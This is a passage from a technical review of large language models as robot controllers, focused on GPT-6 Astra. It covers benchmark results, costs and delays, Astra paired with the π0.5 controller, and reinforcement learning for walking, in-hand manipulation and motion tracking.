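Zhou and colleagues then built LIBERO-GeoMotion, a benchmark whose tasks require little understanding but awkward movements. The robot must line objects up precisely and combine turning with sliding. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded only 11.1% of the time.

Physical robots are harder still to control. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. One of the 33 attempts they kept, across 12 tasks, succeeded fully. Zhou and colleagues report a 40% success rate on real robots without demonstrations. The Joint Research Team tried eight robots and found that success depended most on the task. Astra moved rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

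These figures are compatible given the tasks involved. Many of Zhang and colleagues' attempts involved inserting tubes and chargers or filling a pen holder, tasks that Astra also fails in simulation or on other robots. Their sample was also what remained after a safety stop, so one success in 33 is a poor estimate of Astra's general success rate.

Camera views also affect what the robot can do. When Astra tried to put a flower in a vase with one arm, the gripper's camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. With two arms, Astra moved the free one until its wrist camera had a clear view, and then completed the task. People who record demonstrations usually watch the robot from outside, so their recordings rarely contain this kind of movement for a trained policy to imitate.

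The best simulated scores came with extra steps and demonstrations, the two conditions that are hardest to provide on a real robot. Extra steps are much less useful on hardware because a gripper that presses on the table can trigger a protective stop that ends the trial, and motors overheat during long attempts. Demonstrations for a new task seldom exist when a robot arrives somewhere new.

### The November results

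In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on simulated RoboDojo, nearly three times Astra's September score. That would be evidence of a threefold improvement in the model only if the two harnesses matched, because changes to the harness alone had already raised Astra's score from 9.72% to 81.9%. A useful comparison would use the same step limit, action format and preparation for both models, and would include whether either could call a learned controller.

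Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a test in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. Astra scored 71.0, but no model completed the laundry task.

### An hour of thought for a minute of movement

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per standard RoboDojo attempt, which allows at most 76 seconds of movement. RoboDojo's simulator pauses everything, including objects on conveyor belts, while the model computes, so the delay doesn't lower Astra's scores.

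The cost is also high. The team estimates about $1 per million tokens, a low rate because nearly all the tokens are input that the provider has already processed and stored. On the Generalization tasks, an average attempt used 15.6 million tokens under the standard limit, with a success rate of 28.3%, and 52.5 million under the extended limit, with a success rate of 75.0%. Each success therefore cost roughly $55 under the standard limit and $70 under the extended one, excluding the one-off cost of preparation. The extended limit produced many more successes at a slightly higher cost for each, but an attempt took five and a half hours on average.

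Easier tasks can also be slow. On LIBERO-Long++, where Astra succeeded 97.5% of the time under the standard limit, an attempt took about 53 minutes and used about a million tokens. According to a November index from Playground, an evaluation company, hard tasks required about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. At such prices, a language model might make sense for a rare job that would otherwise need new demonstrations, but hardly for a movement that a factory repeats all day.

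To test how the delay would matter in a home, the team built a simulated apartment in which time doesn't stop. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, when the egg had already charred. There were only a handful of these household runs, but they show a kind of failure that RoboDojo can't detect.

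A language model can avoid some of the delay by writing a program in advance. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write code to play a simulated piano with two robot hands, and the finished program sent a command every 0.05 seconds without calling the model. After 32 practice runs, it scored 0.902 on a measure that combines missed and wrong notes, where 1 is perfect. A reference performance by a reinforcement learning agent scored 0.886. On a harder Chopin excerpt, Astra's code reached only 0.599 after 150 runs. Zhang and colleagues also gave the first program new music without letting Astra revise it. It played a C major scale well (0.903) but a D major scale badly (0.556), which suggests it was more specialized than the model that wrote it.

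### Do the labs train these models for robots?

Zhang and colleagues did no robot training of their own, but OpenAI may have done some beforehand. They could not rule out that Astra's training data included material related to the benchmark. Observers disagree about whether the labs now train their general models on robot data, and the scores alone are not enough to tell.

The main reason to suspect that Astra deliberately practiced in robot simulators is that it scored 22.48%, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same harness. The increase could also come from a general improvement in judging distances and positions from images, if GPT-5.5 fell just short of what a successful grasp requires. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra's depth estimates were typically 2 to 4 cm off in three example tasks, which is accurate enough to pick up many objects but not to insert a tube.

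Astra's strengths and weaknesses are some evidence against heavy training on robot recordings. Policies trained on such recordings do comparatively well at towers, tubes and pouring, and badly at unfamiliar instructions, while Astra shows the opposite pattern. It also does better with gripper positions than with joint angles, and better with forces written as text than with touch-sensor images. This suggests that Astra works out geometry from general knowledge, but some practice at picking up and placing objects in simulation might produce the same results, so the evidence is weak.

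If Astra had little or no robot training, its results are the strongest evidence so far of transfer into physical control. Learning from text, images and code would have produced a skill that Gato and the VLAs needed robot data to acquire. That would also weaken Drexler's argument from cost, since the robot would depend on the abilities that were supposed to be spare. Robot control should then keep improving as general models do, even without new demonstrations.

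If the labs did train for robots, Astra would be more like a very large successor to Gato, with robot control added to its training mix. It would still be a generalist policy, able to chat, write software and operate several unfamiliar robots. But progress would depend on how much robot training the labs add, and success with a familiar kind of arm and table would be weaker evidence of success with new ones. For a company that only wants to use the model, the difference hardly matters unless the training didn't cover its robot or job.

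## Does a language model do better with a specialised controller beneath it?

A language model usually controls a robot better with a learned controller beneath it, if the controller's training covers the task. Otherwise the controller may not improve performance, or may even make it worse. The most direct evidence comes from *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (September 2026) by the robotics company Galbot, which tested GPT-6 Astra alone and paired with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on the same simulated tasks.

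### Menus of skills and written programs

Earlier hybrids gave the language model much less say over the movement. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, offered it a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", each with a learned controller. SayCan chose the skill with the highest value of

p(skill | instruction) × p(success | skill, current scene).

The language model supplied the first number, and a separately trained network supplied the second. Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no sponge in view, the other network might estimate their chances of success at 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The language model does not influence how the arm moves once a skill has started.

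Code as Policies, also from Google, had the language model write a short program that called ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. Programs can contain loops and arithmetic, so they can express "10 cm to the left of the bowl" without a separate skill for it. But the robot is still limited to movements that the available functions can produce.

### How Astra reviews a proposed movement

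In Galbot's pairing, Astra can intervene in the middle of a movement. On RoboDojo, the two-armed benchmark on which Astra alone had narrowly beaten the best public policy, the cycle runs as follows:

1. π0.5 receives the camera images and proposes 50 steps of joint commands, or two seconds of movement.
2. Ordinary software calculates where those commands would take the two grippers, so that Astra can compare the plan with what it sees.
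3. If the plan looks right, Astra accepts between one and 15 steps from the start of it. The robot never executes the rest, so even a full acceptance covers only 0.6 seconds.
4. If the plan looks wrong, Astra replaces it with gripper targets of its own, for one to five steps.
5. The robot moves, and Astra receives new images.

One trial on a related disk-stacking task shows why the short stretches matter. π0.5 proposed releasing a disk that was still above the stack. Astra kept hold of the disk, lowered it in small steps until it touched the stack, and then let π0.5 release it and withdraw the hand. But in another trial, Astra twice moved the disk away from its destination, and the disk got there only after Astra handed control back to π0.5.

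### A controller trained for the job

The Galbot team used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for RoboDojo and made five attempts at each of ten tasks. The pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts and Astra alone in 13. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the steps that the pair executed. The scores below give partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| RoboDojo task | π0.5 alone (published) | Astra alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
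| Put bottles in a bin | 79.9 | 36 | 100 |
| Fold clothes | 29.1 | 40 | 100 |
| Build a tower | 37.7 | 12 | 64 |
| Imitate a sorting sequence | 1.6 | 0 | 53 |
| Make a kong in mahjong | 26.7 | 0 | 40 |
| Classify objects | 24.7 | 100 | 71 |
| Classify objects by language | 0.6 | 60 | 38 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 24.4 | 37.8 | 62.6 |

The pair improved most on tasks with difficult movements, but did worse on two sorting tasks that Astra already handled fairly well. The best specialists still outscored the pair on the tower and mahjong tasks.

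Fifty attempts are too few to measure the pair's lead over Astra precisely. If the attempts were independent, the true lead could be anywhere from about 3 to 39 percentage points. The comparison with π0.5 is weaker still, because the team took that model's scores from the leaderboard and chose mostly tasks it does badly on. The pair would probably lead π0.5 by less across the whole benchmark.

Pairing Astra with π0.5 also cut token use by 45%, because Astra made about 76 decisions per attempt instead of 155. At roughly $1 per million tokens, each success cost about $26 with π0.5 and $87 without it. Even so, making 76 decisions for 34 seconds of movement would be far too slow for most real work.

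The team's tests on ten tasks with simulated five-fingered hands give a better comparison, because all three systems ran on the same 50 cases. The team had fine-tuned a single π0.5 model on 100 demonstrations of each task. Astra and π0.5 together averaged 61.6 points out of 100, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 alone and 16.6 for Astra alone. The pair beat π0.5 alone on eight tasks and tied with it on two, which would rarely happen by chance if the pair and π0.5 alone were equally good.

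Astra supplied only 12% of the pair's steps in these tests, mostly taking over after π0.5 had missed a grasp, dropped something or put it in the wrong place. When Astra had to control the fingers itself, it sometimes closed them all at once and pushed the object away. It did no better at turning an object within the hand or making a humanoid walk. Its poor finger control also limited the pair, because if an object fell into a position π0.5 couldn't handle, Astra had to invent a new grasp and often failed.

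### When the controller doesn't know the task

RoboLab supplies no training data for its tasks, so π0.5 had only its training on a general collection of robot recordings to rely on. On ten tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down with one arm, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, Astra and π0.5 together in 46, and π0.5 alone in 18.

The difference of three attempts between Astra and the pair could easily be chance, but π0.5 no longer brought any visible benefit on RoboLab. Astra's 98% should also be read with some caution, because Galbot allowed it repeat attempts. In the larger RoboLab test described earlier, Astra succeeded only 57.1% of the time, so these ten tasks were probably among the easier ones.

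RoboCasa365, a benchmark of kitchen tasks for a mobile robot, is more informative because it includes tasks inside and outside π0.5's training. Each system made 25 attempts at each group:

| Task group | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills from π0.5's training | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Combinations from π0.5's training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| New combinations | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Total of 75 | 17 | 25 | 29 |

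The pair does better than Astra alone on tasks that π0.5 has practised and worse on new combinations. The overall difference of four successes is too small to mean much, as are the six-success lead on single skills and the five-success deficit on new combinations when taken separately. The change from a lead to a deficit is harder to attribute to chance, although each group contains only five tasks.

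A simplified calculation shows why the ranking can reverse. Suppose π0.5's proposal is right with probability q, and Astra always accepts a right one. Astra spots a wrong one with probability r and then makes the movement itself, succeeding with probability a. The pair's chance of success is

q + (1 − q) · r · a.

If Astra spotted every wrong proposal (r = 1), the success rate could never fall below a, so a controller could do no harm. If it spotted only 80% of them, a controller would have to be right more than 8% of the time to help with a delicate movement that Astra makes correctly 30% of the time, and more than 79% of the time to help with a simple movement that Astra makes correctly 95% of the time.

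The calculation leaves out two other losses. Reviewing bad proposals uses up Astra's limited number of decisions, and the Galbot team suspect this happened on RoboLab. Astra can also reject or spoil good proposals. On two RoboCasa365 tasks, setting up a coffee mug and washing lettuce, π0.5 alone succeeded in five of ten attempts, while Astra alone and the two together failed every time.

Fine-tuning a controller on other tasks may not be enough to make it useful to a language model. Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICTR*, tested a fine-tuned π0.5 on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot and reported success rates of both 6.2% and 2.7%. Letting the controller look up relevant moments from ten demonstrations of the new task raised the rate to about 24%.

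### Giving orders or checking the work

In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compared several ways of dividing the work on RoboDojo, using π0.5 fine-tuned for the benchmark:

| Setup | Success rate | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's actions one at a time | 23.6% | 7.7 |
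| Astra reviews them four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra reviews actions, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Setting subgoals, the approach closest to SayCan's, did no better than running π0.5 alone. A sensible subgoal helps little if the controller can't achieve it and nobody corrects the movement. Reviewing four actions at a time raised the success rate by about two thirds over Astra working alone and cost only slightly more. A version that combined demonstrations, review and a flexible number of actions reached 49.17% on the official leaderboard, compared with 29.6% for Awomo-0.5.

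Other October tests favour direct control over delegation. RoboMME is a benchmark for tasks that require memory, such as counting or tracking where something went. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) when it commanded the gripper itself. A three-level system with Astra as its planner had reached 79.1%, though the two also differed in software, training and number of runs. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes a test by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it chose preset motions from written descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it used images to steer the robot.

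These results don't contradict Galbot's, because much of what Astra can do with images goes unused when it chooses from a menu but not when it reviews proposals.

### Writing the controller instead

A language model can also program a robot in advance, as in Code as Policies. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the exercise in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

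On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the dog's camera, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with the older Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. But Claude's program couldn't bring the ball back. It got the dog behind the ball but then pushed the ball with too little control, because nudging a rolling ball requires constant small corrections. Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks involved low-level motor control, so the experiment tested whether Claude could use a robot's existing controls, not whether it could replace them.

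NVIDIA calls this approach "agentic robotics". *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes it as using frontier models to write interpretable code for robots. In NVIDIA's ASPIRE system, a coding agent writes and runs a control program. If the program fails, the agent checks the record to find whether the vision, the grasp or the planned path was at fault, then fixes the program and saves what worked in a library of skills. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), NVIDIA's Jim Fan said the team switched ASPIRE to Astra on the day the model was released and it reached 99% on LIBERO-PRO's 80 tasks overnight. Astra had scored 98.25% on the same benchmark by choosing its own movements, so LIBERO-PRO can't show which approach is better.

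NVIDIA researchers have also studied direct control. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) cites Astranomy, a project by Yang, Khetan and Zhang that examines Astra itself as a robot policy. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Astra had a success rate of 66.3% in direct control and 74.8% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The 8.5-point advantage is plausible but hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark and the number of attempts.

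### What the general model replaces

Astra's use of π0.5 resembles Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services in that a general system gets a bounded result from a component with specialised training. The hand experiments also support his view that such training is worth the effort. With 1,000 demonstrations, π0.5 outscored a far larger general model, and the two together did better than either alone.

This setup differs from what Drexler described because Astra can also do much of π0.5's work. It can override π0.5 several times within a few seconds, and it did better without π0.5 on new combinations of kitchen tasks. Drexler expected developers to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, but here the overlap is useful because it lets Astra detect a bad grasp and try another.

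The general language model therefore seems able to replace separate software for planning a task, detecting mistakes and recovering from them. For simple picking and placing, it can sometimes replace the motion policy too, if the delay is acceptable. A company with a new robot could start with the language model alone and pay for demonstrations only of the movements the model keeps getting wrong.

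## Do walking and in-hand manipulation still need specialists?

Walking and in-hand manipulation still need controllers trained specifically for movement, but a single controller can now cover thousands of motions, and sometimes several robots. In-hand manipulation means using the fingers to move an object while holding it, such as turning a cube. Most of the arm policies described so far learned by imitation, but developers usually train controllers for legs and fingers with sim-to-real reinforcement learning.

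### A reward for walking

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a complete recipe for ANYmal, a four-legged robot:

1. The simulator places 4,096 copies of the robot on slopes, stairs and rough ground, and gives each a random speed and heading to follow.
2. Fifty times a second, the policy receives each robot's speed, joint positions and nearby terrain heights, and outputs a target angle for every joint. A simple formula converts the gap between the target and the actual angle into a motor torque.
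3. A reward function scores the result.
4. After 24 steps per robot, or about half a second, training updates the policy's weights.

Rudin and colleagues repeated this cycle 1,500 times in under 20 minutes on one graphics card, giving the robots a combined 34 days of simulated walking practice.

The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. In the table, v is the velocity of the robot's body, ω is its rate of rotation, q stands for the joint angles, and an asterisk marks a commanded value. The function φ(e) = exp(−‖e‖²/0.25) equals 1 when the error e is zero and falls quickly as the error grows.

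| Term | Weight | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| φ(v*ₓᵧ − vₓᵧ) | 1 | Moving at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction |
| φ(ω*_z − ω_z) | 0.5 | Turning at the commanded rate |
| −v_z² | 4 | Not bouncing up and down |
| −‖ωₓᵧ‖² | 0.05 | Not rolling or pitching |
| −‖joint accelerations‖² − ‖joint velocities‖² | 0.001 | Calm joint movements |
| −‖torques‖² | 0.00002 | Low motor effort |
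| −‖rate of change of q*‖² | 0.25 | Smooth commands |
| −number of collisions | 0.001 | Keeping knees and shins clear of obstacles |
| Σ(time each foot spends in the air − 0.5 s) | 2 | Longer steps |

If the command is to walk forward at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still scores exp(−4), or about 0.02, on the first term, while one that walks at 0.8 metres per second scores 0.85. If the walking robot's body also bounces at 0.3 metres per second, the third term subtracts 4 × 0.09 = 0.36.

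No reward term specifies a gait, yet the policy always learned to trot. It also tended to develop odd behaviors, such as dragging a leg, until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the reward weights. The same method worked on a two-legged robot only after they added a reward for standing on one foot. Much of the human effort in training this kind of specialist therefore goes into designing the reward.

A policy trained in one exact simulation may depend on details that differ in reality. To prevent this, developers use domain randomisation. The simulator gives each robot a different ground friction (a coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25), adds noise to the sensor readings and shoves the robots every ten seconds. Training also follows a curriculum, in which a robot that crosses its patch of terrain moves on to higher steps or steeper slopes, and one that covers less than half the required distance moves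 back to easier terrain.

### A teacher that knows more than the robot

A simulator can report things that a real robot can't measure, such as how slippery the ground is. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this to train ANYmal at ETH Zurich. A teacher policy first learned by reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the terrain, the friction and the forces on each foot. A student policy then learned to copy it using only a recent history of readings from the joints and the motion sensor. Training minimised

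L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²,

where ā is the teacher's action, l̄ is its internal summary of the terrain and contacts, and a and l are the student's versions. To match l̄, the student has to infer the ground from what its legs have just felt. If a foot stops too early in its swing, for example, it has probably hit a step.

The teacher corrected the student's actions during practice, as in the training of Gato's block-stacking teacher. Lee and colleagues also tried training a network directly by reinforcement learning, using only the student's inputs, but it failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time.

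The policy was trained only on rigid simulated ground, but it walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. It also drove two robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. It could climb steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, which it had never done in training. However, the policy had no vision, and Lee and colleagues note that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

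### A cube and a racing drone

Two other projects showed that the approach works for more than legged robots. OpenAI trained a human-like robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a block to one target orientation after another. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a reward equal to the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. The researchers varied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to half, and altered gravity slightly. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to a heavy block or a slow finger after a few movements, without a separate teacher.

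This took 384 machines, which together produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Rudin and colleagues say the training took up to 14 days. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports training a similar cube-turning policy for a cheaper hand within 30 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, beat human champions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it in simulation, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. They then recorded real flights on the track, measured how the drone's behaviour and position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and continued training. Swift won five of nine races against one champion, four of seven against another and six of nine against the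 third.

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which could easily happen between evenly matched opponents, but it also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It was a very narrow specialist. Its simulator included errors measured on that one track, a change in lighting could make its vision system fail, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, as the human pilots could.

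### Legs are ahead of fingers

Training a specialist walking policy for a humanoid now takes about 15 minutes. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on a single consumer graphics card. The simulation included rough ground, delayed commands and regular shoves. Earlier humanoid rewards often had more than 20 terms, but their reward had fewer than ten and was nearly the same for both robots. The penalties started small and grew as the robot learned to stay up, and a fifth of the commands were to stand still. With more computing power, the same method taught a real G1 a dance lasting over two minutes. The paper demonstrates the policies on real robots but doesn't report success rates.

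Such short training times weaken one argument for generalists. If a new specialist takes 15 minutes to train, skipping that training saves little. A general model would have to save engineers' time instead, or do things the specialist can't.

Finger control is much less reliable. *DexMani* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of human hands to guide reinforcement learning, because each time a finger lets go of the object and touches it again, the hand must end up in a position to keep turning it. The method beat the alternatives tested but averaged only 57.5% success on the LEAP Hand, a low-cost research hand. In the *MuJoCo Playground* tests, the cube tended to get stuck between the fingers and the palm.

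Developers often make the problem easier. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) limits rotation to one axis because its hand has only 12 joints. The working policy receives the joint angles, the joint torques and the cube's position, while the cube's orientation is available only during training. To teach grasping, the paper fixes the simulated hand upside down and drops objects towards the palm, which requires far less exploration than picking them up from a table.

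Some specialist policies for in-hand manipulation generalise across objects. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a policy called HORA was trained only on simulated cylinders and then rotated dozens of real objects around one axis, estimating their properties from its joint readings alone. The survey describes teacher-student training as nearly universal for robotic hands.

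### GPT-6 Astra against trained controllers

Galbot's study *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* provides the most direct comparison between a general language model and movement specialists. In four simulated tasks, the object was already in the hand, and Astra sent commands to all 16 or 22 of the hand's joints. The specialists were reinforcement learning policies, a separate one for each task, and they started from the same five positions as Astra.

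| In-hand task | Measure | Astra | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a cylinder rotating | Share of steps close to the moving target | 0.5% | 76.9% |
| Keep a box rotating | The same | 4.4% | 63.5% |
| Slide a cylinder to a new position | Successes | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Slide and turn a cylinder | Successes | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Astra held on to the box in all five attempts but turned it too slowly. To keep an object rotating, some fingers have to let go and find a new position while the others support it, but Astra mostly kept the same grip. The specialists could choose a new action at each of the 20 steps per second, while Astra committed to as many as five steps at a time. Four of the five starting positions for the box also overlapped with the specialist's training. Neither advantage seems enough to explain gaps this large.

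Galbot also tested Astra on an obstacle course with a simulated G1. The usual system for this course, PASSAGE, has one learned network that plans the body's motion and another that makes the robot follow the plan. Galbot replaced only the planner with Astra. For each half-second of motion, Astra had to write 1,625 numbers describing the positions and speeds of the body and its 29 joints at 25 moments.

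PASSAGE reached the goal in 13.2 seconds. Astra fell on its first attempt, and on the next three it stayed upright but made almost no progress. Before the fifth, Galbot gave it a recording of someone walking, adapted to the robot's body. Astra then stayed upright for the full 30 seconds and got 2.6 metres closer to the goal, but was still 6.5 metres away. The attempts were all on one course, and the later ones used notes from the earlier ones, so they don't show how often Astra would fail at walking in general.

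That 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each:

250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s, and 9,965 / 30 ≈ 332.

Astra therefore needed about 2 hours and 46 minutes, or 332 times as long as the movement lasted. The simulator paused the physics during each call. A real robot would have needed a new plan every 0.12 seconds on average. PASSAGE's planner takes about 0.08 seconds per plan, so it could keep up.

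Astra did much better when it only had to decide where to go. It followed spoken-style route instructions through simulated buildings and reached the destination in 46 of 50 tests, compared with 36 for the best navigation model tested. Ordinary software turned Astra's choices into fixed steps and turns. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, Astra gave simple commands, such as a walking speed, to pretrained body controllers. It outscored the best of three published reinforcement learning agents on 13 of 30 tasks, and passed the benchmark's threshold for walking but not for running. The pretrained controllers and written guidance account for part of those scores, since the reinforcement learning agents had to learn each task from scratch.

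### Why web knowledge helps so little

The web lacks motor commands for walking, just as it lacked arm commands for wiping in RT-2's case. Motion capture doesn't supply them either, because it records a person's pose, and a robot with different weight and proportions needs different forces to reach the same pose. A person can steer a robot arm by remote control to record demonstrations, but can't adjust a humanoid's ankles and knees many times a second to keep it upright. Reinforcement learning generates the missing data by trying commands and recording their effects.

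Balance also leaves little time to think. A robot that tips over behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and a small lean θ₀ grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.8 metres, a lean of one degree becomes about 17 degrees within a second. The humanoid controller in *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) therefore sends new joint targets 50 times a second, while a simpler controller beneath it corrects the motors 500 times a second. A model that takes 40 seconds to answer could plan a walk, but it couldn't prevent a fall.

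Contact is the third difficulty. Cameras and laser scanners can't reliably measure friction or how far the ground will give way, as Lee and colleagues point out, and snow or tall grass can hide the ground. A hand often blocks the camera's view of its own fingertips. Touch sensors could help, but they are hard to simulate, so the OpenAI team left its hand's touch readings out of the policy's inputs and tracked the fingertips with 16 external cameras.

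### One controller for thousands of motions

A general motion tracker is a policy that makes a robot copy whatever movement it receives as a reference. The reward always measures how closely the robot's body matches the reference, so developers don't have to design a new one for dancing or crawling. Human recordings supply the poses, and reinforcement learning finds the joint commands that reproduce them.

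NVIDIA's SONIC is the largest of these in the literature covered here. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started from 700 hours of motion capture and trained a network with 42 million parameters on 128 GPUs for a week. In simulation, the network followed 98.5% of 7,016 clips of kinds of movement absent from its training. On a real G1 robot, it completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each. Its tracking was least accurate at the feet, which were off by an average of 54 mm on the real robot and 29 mm in simulation.

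Luo and colleagues also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller built for walking, in simulation at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second. SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86, with OpenHomie's failures concentrated above about 2 metres per second. If the runs were spread evenly over the speeds, OpenHomie could have had this result while rarely falling at ordinary walking pace. The test is therefore good evidence that broad training extends the range of speeds a controller can handle, but only weak evidence that it improves normal walking.

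SONIC replaces separate specialists for walking, crawling, boxing and many other movements with one set of weights. It is still a specialist in that it controls one type of robot and needs something else to decide which motion to make. It is also trained much like one, with simulated pushes, randomised physics and a second network that receives information hidden from the first.

Combining so many motions can cause interference. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) describes fine-tuning a general tracker into separate experts for groups of motions, such as walking and jumping, that conflict with each other. This is a step toward a single general controller. *ResMimic* (2025) keeps the general tracker and adds a learned correction for carrying and handling objects. Unfamiliar ground can also require extra training. A tracker in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) could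 squat on a soft mattress it had never encountered, but its developers concluded that walking stably there would need dedicated training.

### One controller for many robots

Other researchers vary the robot's body during training, just as they vary friction. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one walking policy on 50 robots with two, four or six legs. Random changes to their bodies produced up to 10 million variants in a single training run. The policy controlled real humanoid and four-legged robots that it had never trained on.

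How well a walking policy transfers to a new body depends on how unusual that body is. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained a policy on 817 simulated bodies. The policy worked without adjustment on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid, although it transferred less well to the humanoid. When the researchers restricted the four-legged robot's knee joints to 20% of their normal range, it walked with a stable limp.

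Getting up after a fall is harder to transfer. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) describes policies trained on six humanoids and tested on a seventh. Average success was 72% when the seventh was a robot called Wolfgang, but only 17% to 42% when it was any of the other six. Differences between hands can also prevent transfer. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a cube-turning policy trained on the Allegro hand relied on that hand's unusual sideways joints and failed almost completely on two hands without them.

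A many-body policy can therefore replace the walking specialist for a robot similar to those it was trained on. For other robots, it is more useful as a starting point. *H-Zero* (2025) pretrained a policy on many humanoid variants, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of experience with the new robot. This worked better than training from scratch.

### Vision-language-action models that use the whole body

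A general model can also control a movement specialist. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a newer version of the VLA described earlier, to control SONIC on a real humanoid. In the hardest task, the robot picked up a drink can, walked to a bin, opened the lid by stepping on a pedal and threw the can in. It succeeded in six of ten attempts. The average success rate over five tasks was 75%, with 10 to 20 attempts at each.

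The VLA, GR00T, took over the decisions about what to do and where to step, while SONIC continued to handle balance. GR00T sent SONIC the next motion in a compressed code that SONIC had learned during its own training. When GR00T had to specify explicit body poses instead, success on the drink-can task fell from 60% to zero.

Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole body and might go further, replacing the movement specialist altogether. Parada's announcement doesn't specify whether a separately trained balance controller runs beneath the model, as in Figure's Helix 02. Without that detail or a comparison with a dedicated walking policy, it is hard to tell how much of the specialist's work the VLA does. The model's results with fingers were uneven, and Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can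 now walk a humanoid across the room*.

### Language models that write the reward

A language model may be able to train a robot to walk even if it can't control the robot's walking itself. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes 16 candidate reward functions as code, and the software trains a policy with each in simulation. The language model then receives statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes a new set. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, with an average improvement of 52%. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen using one of Eureka's rewards.

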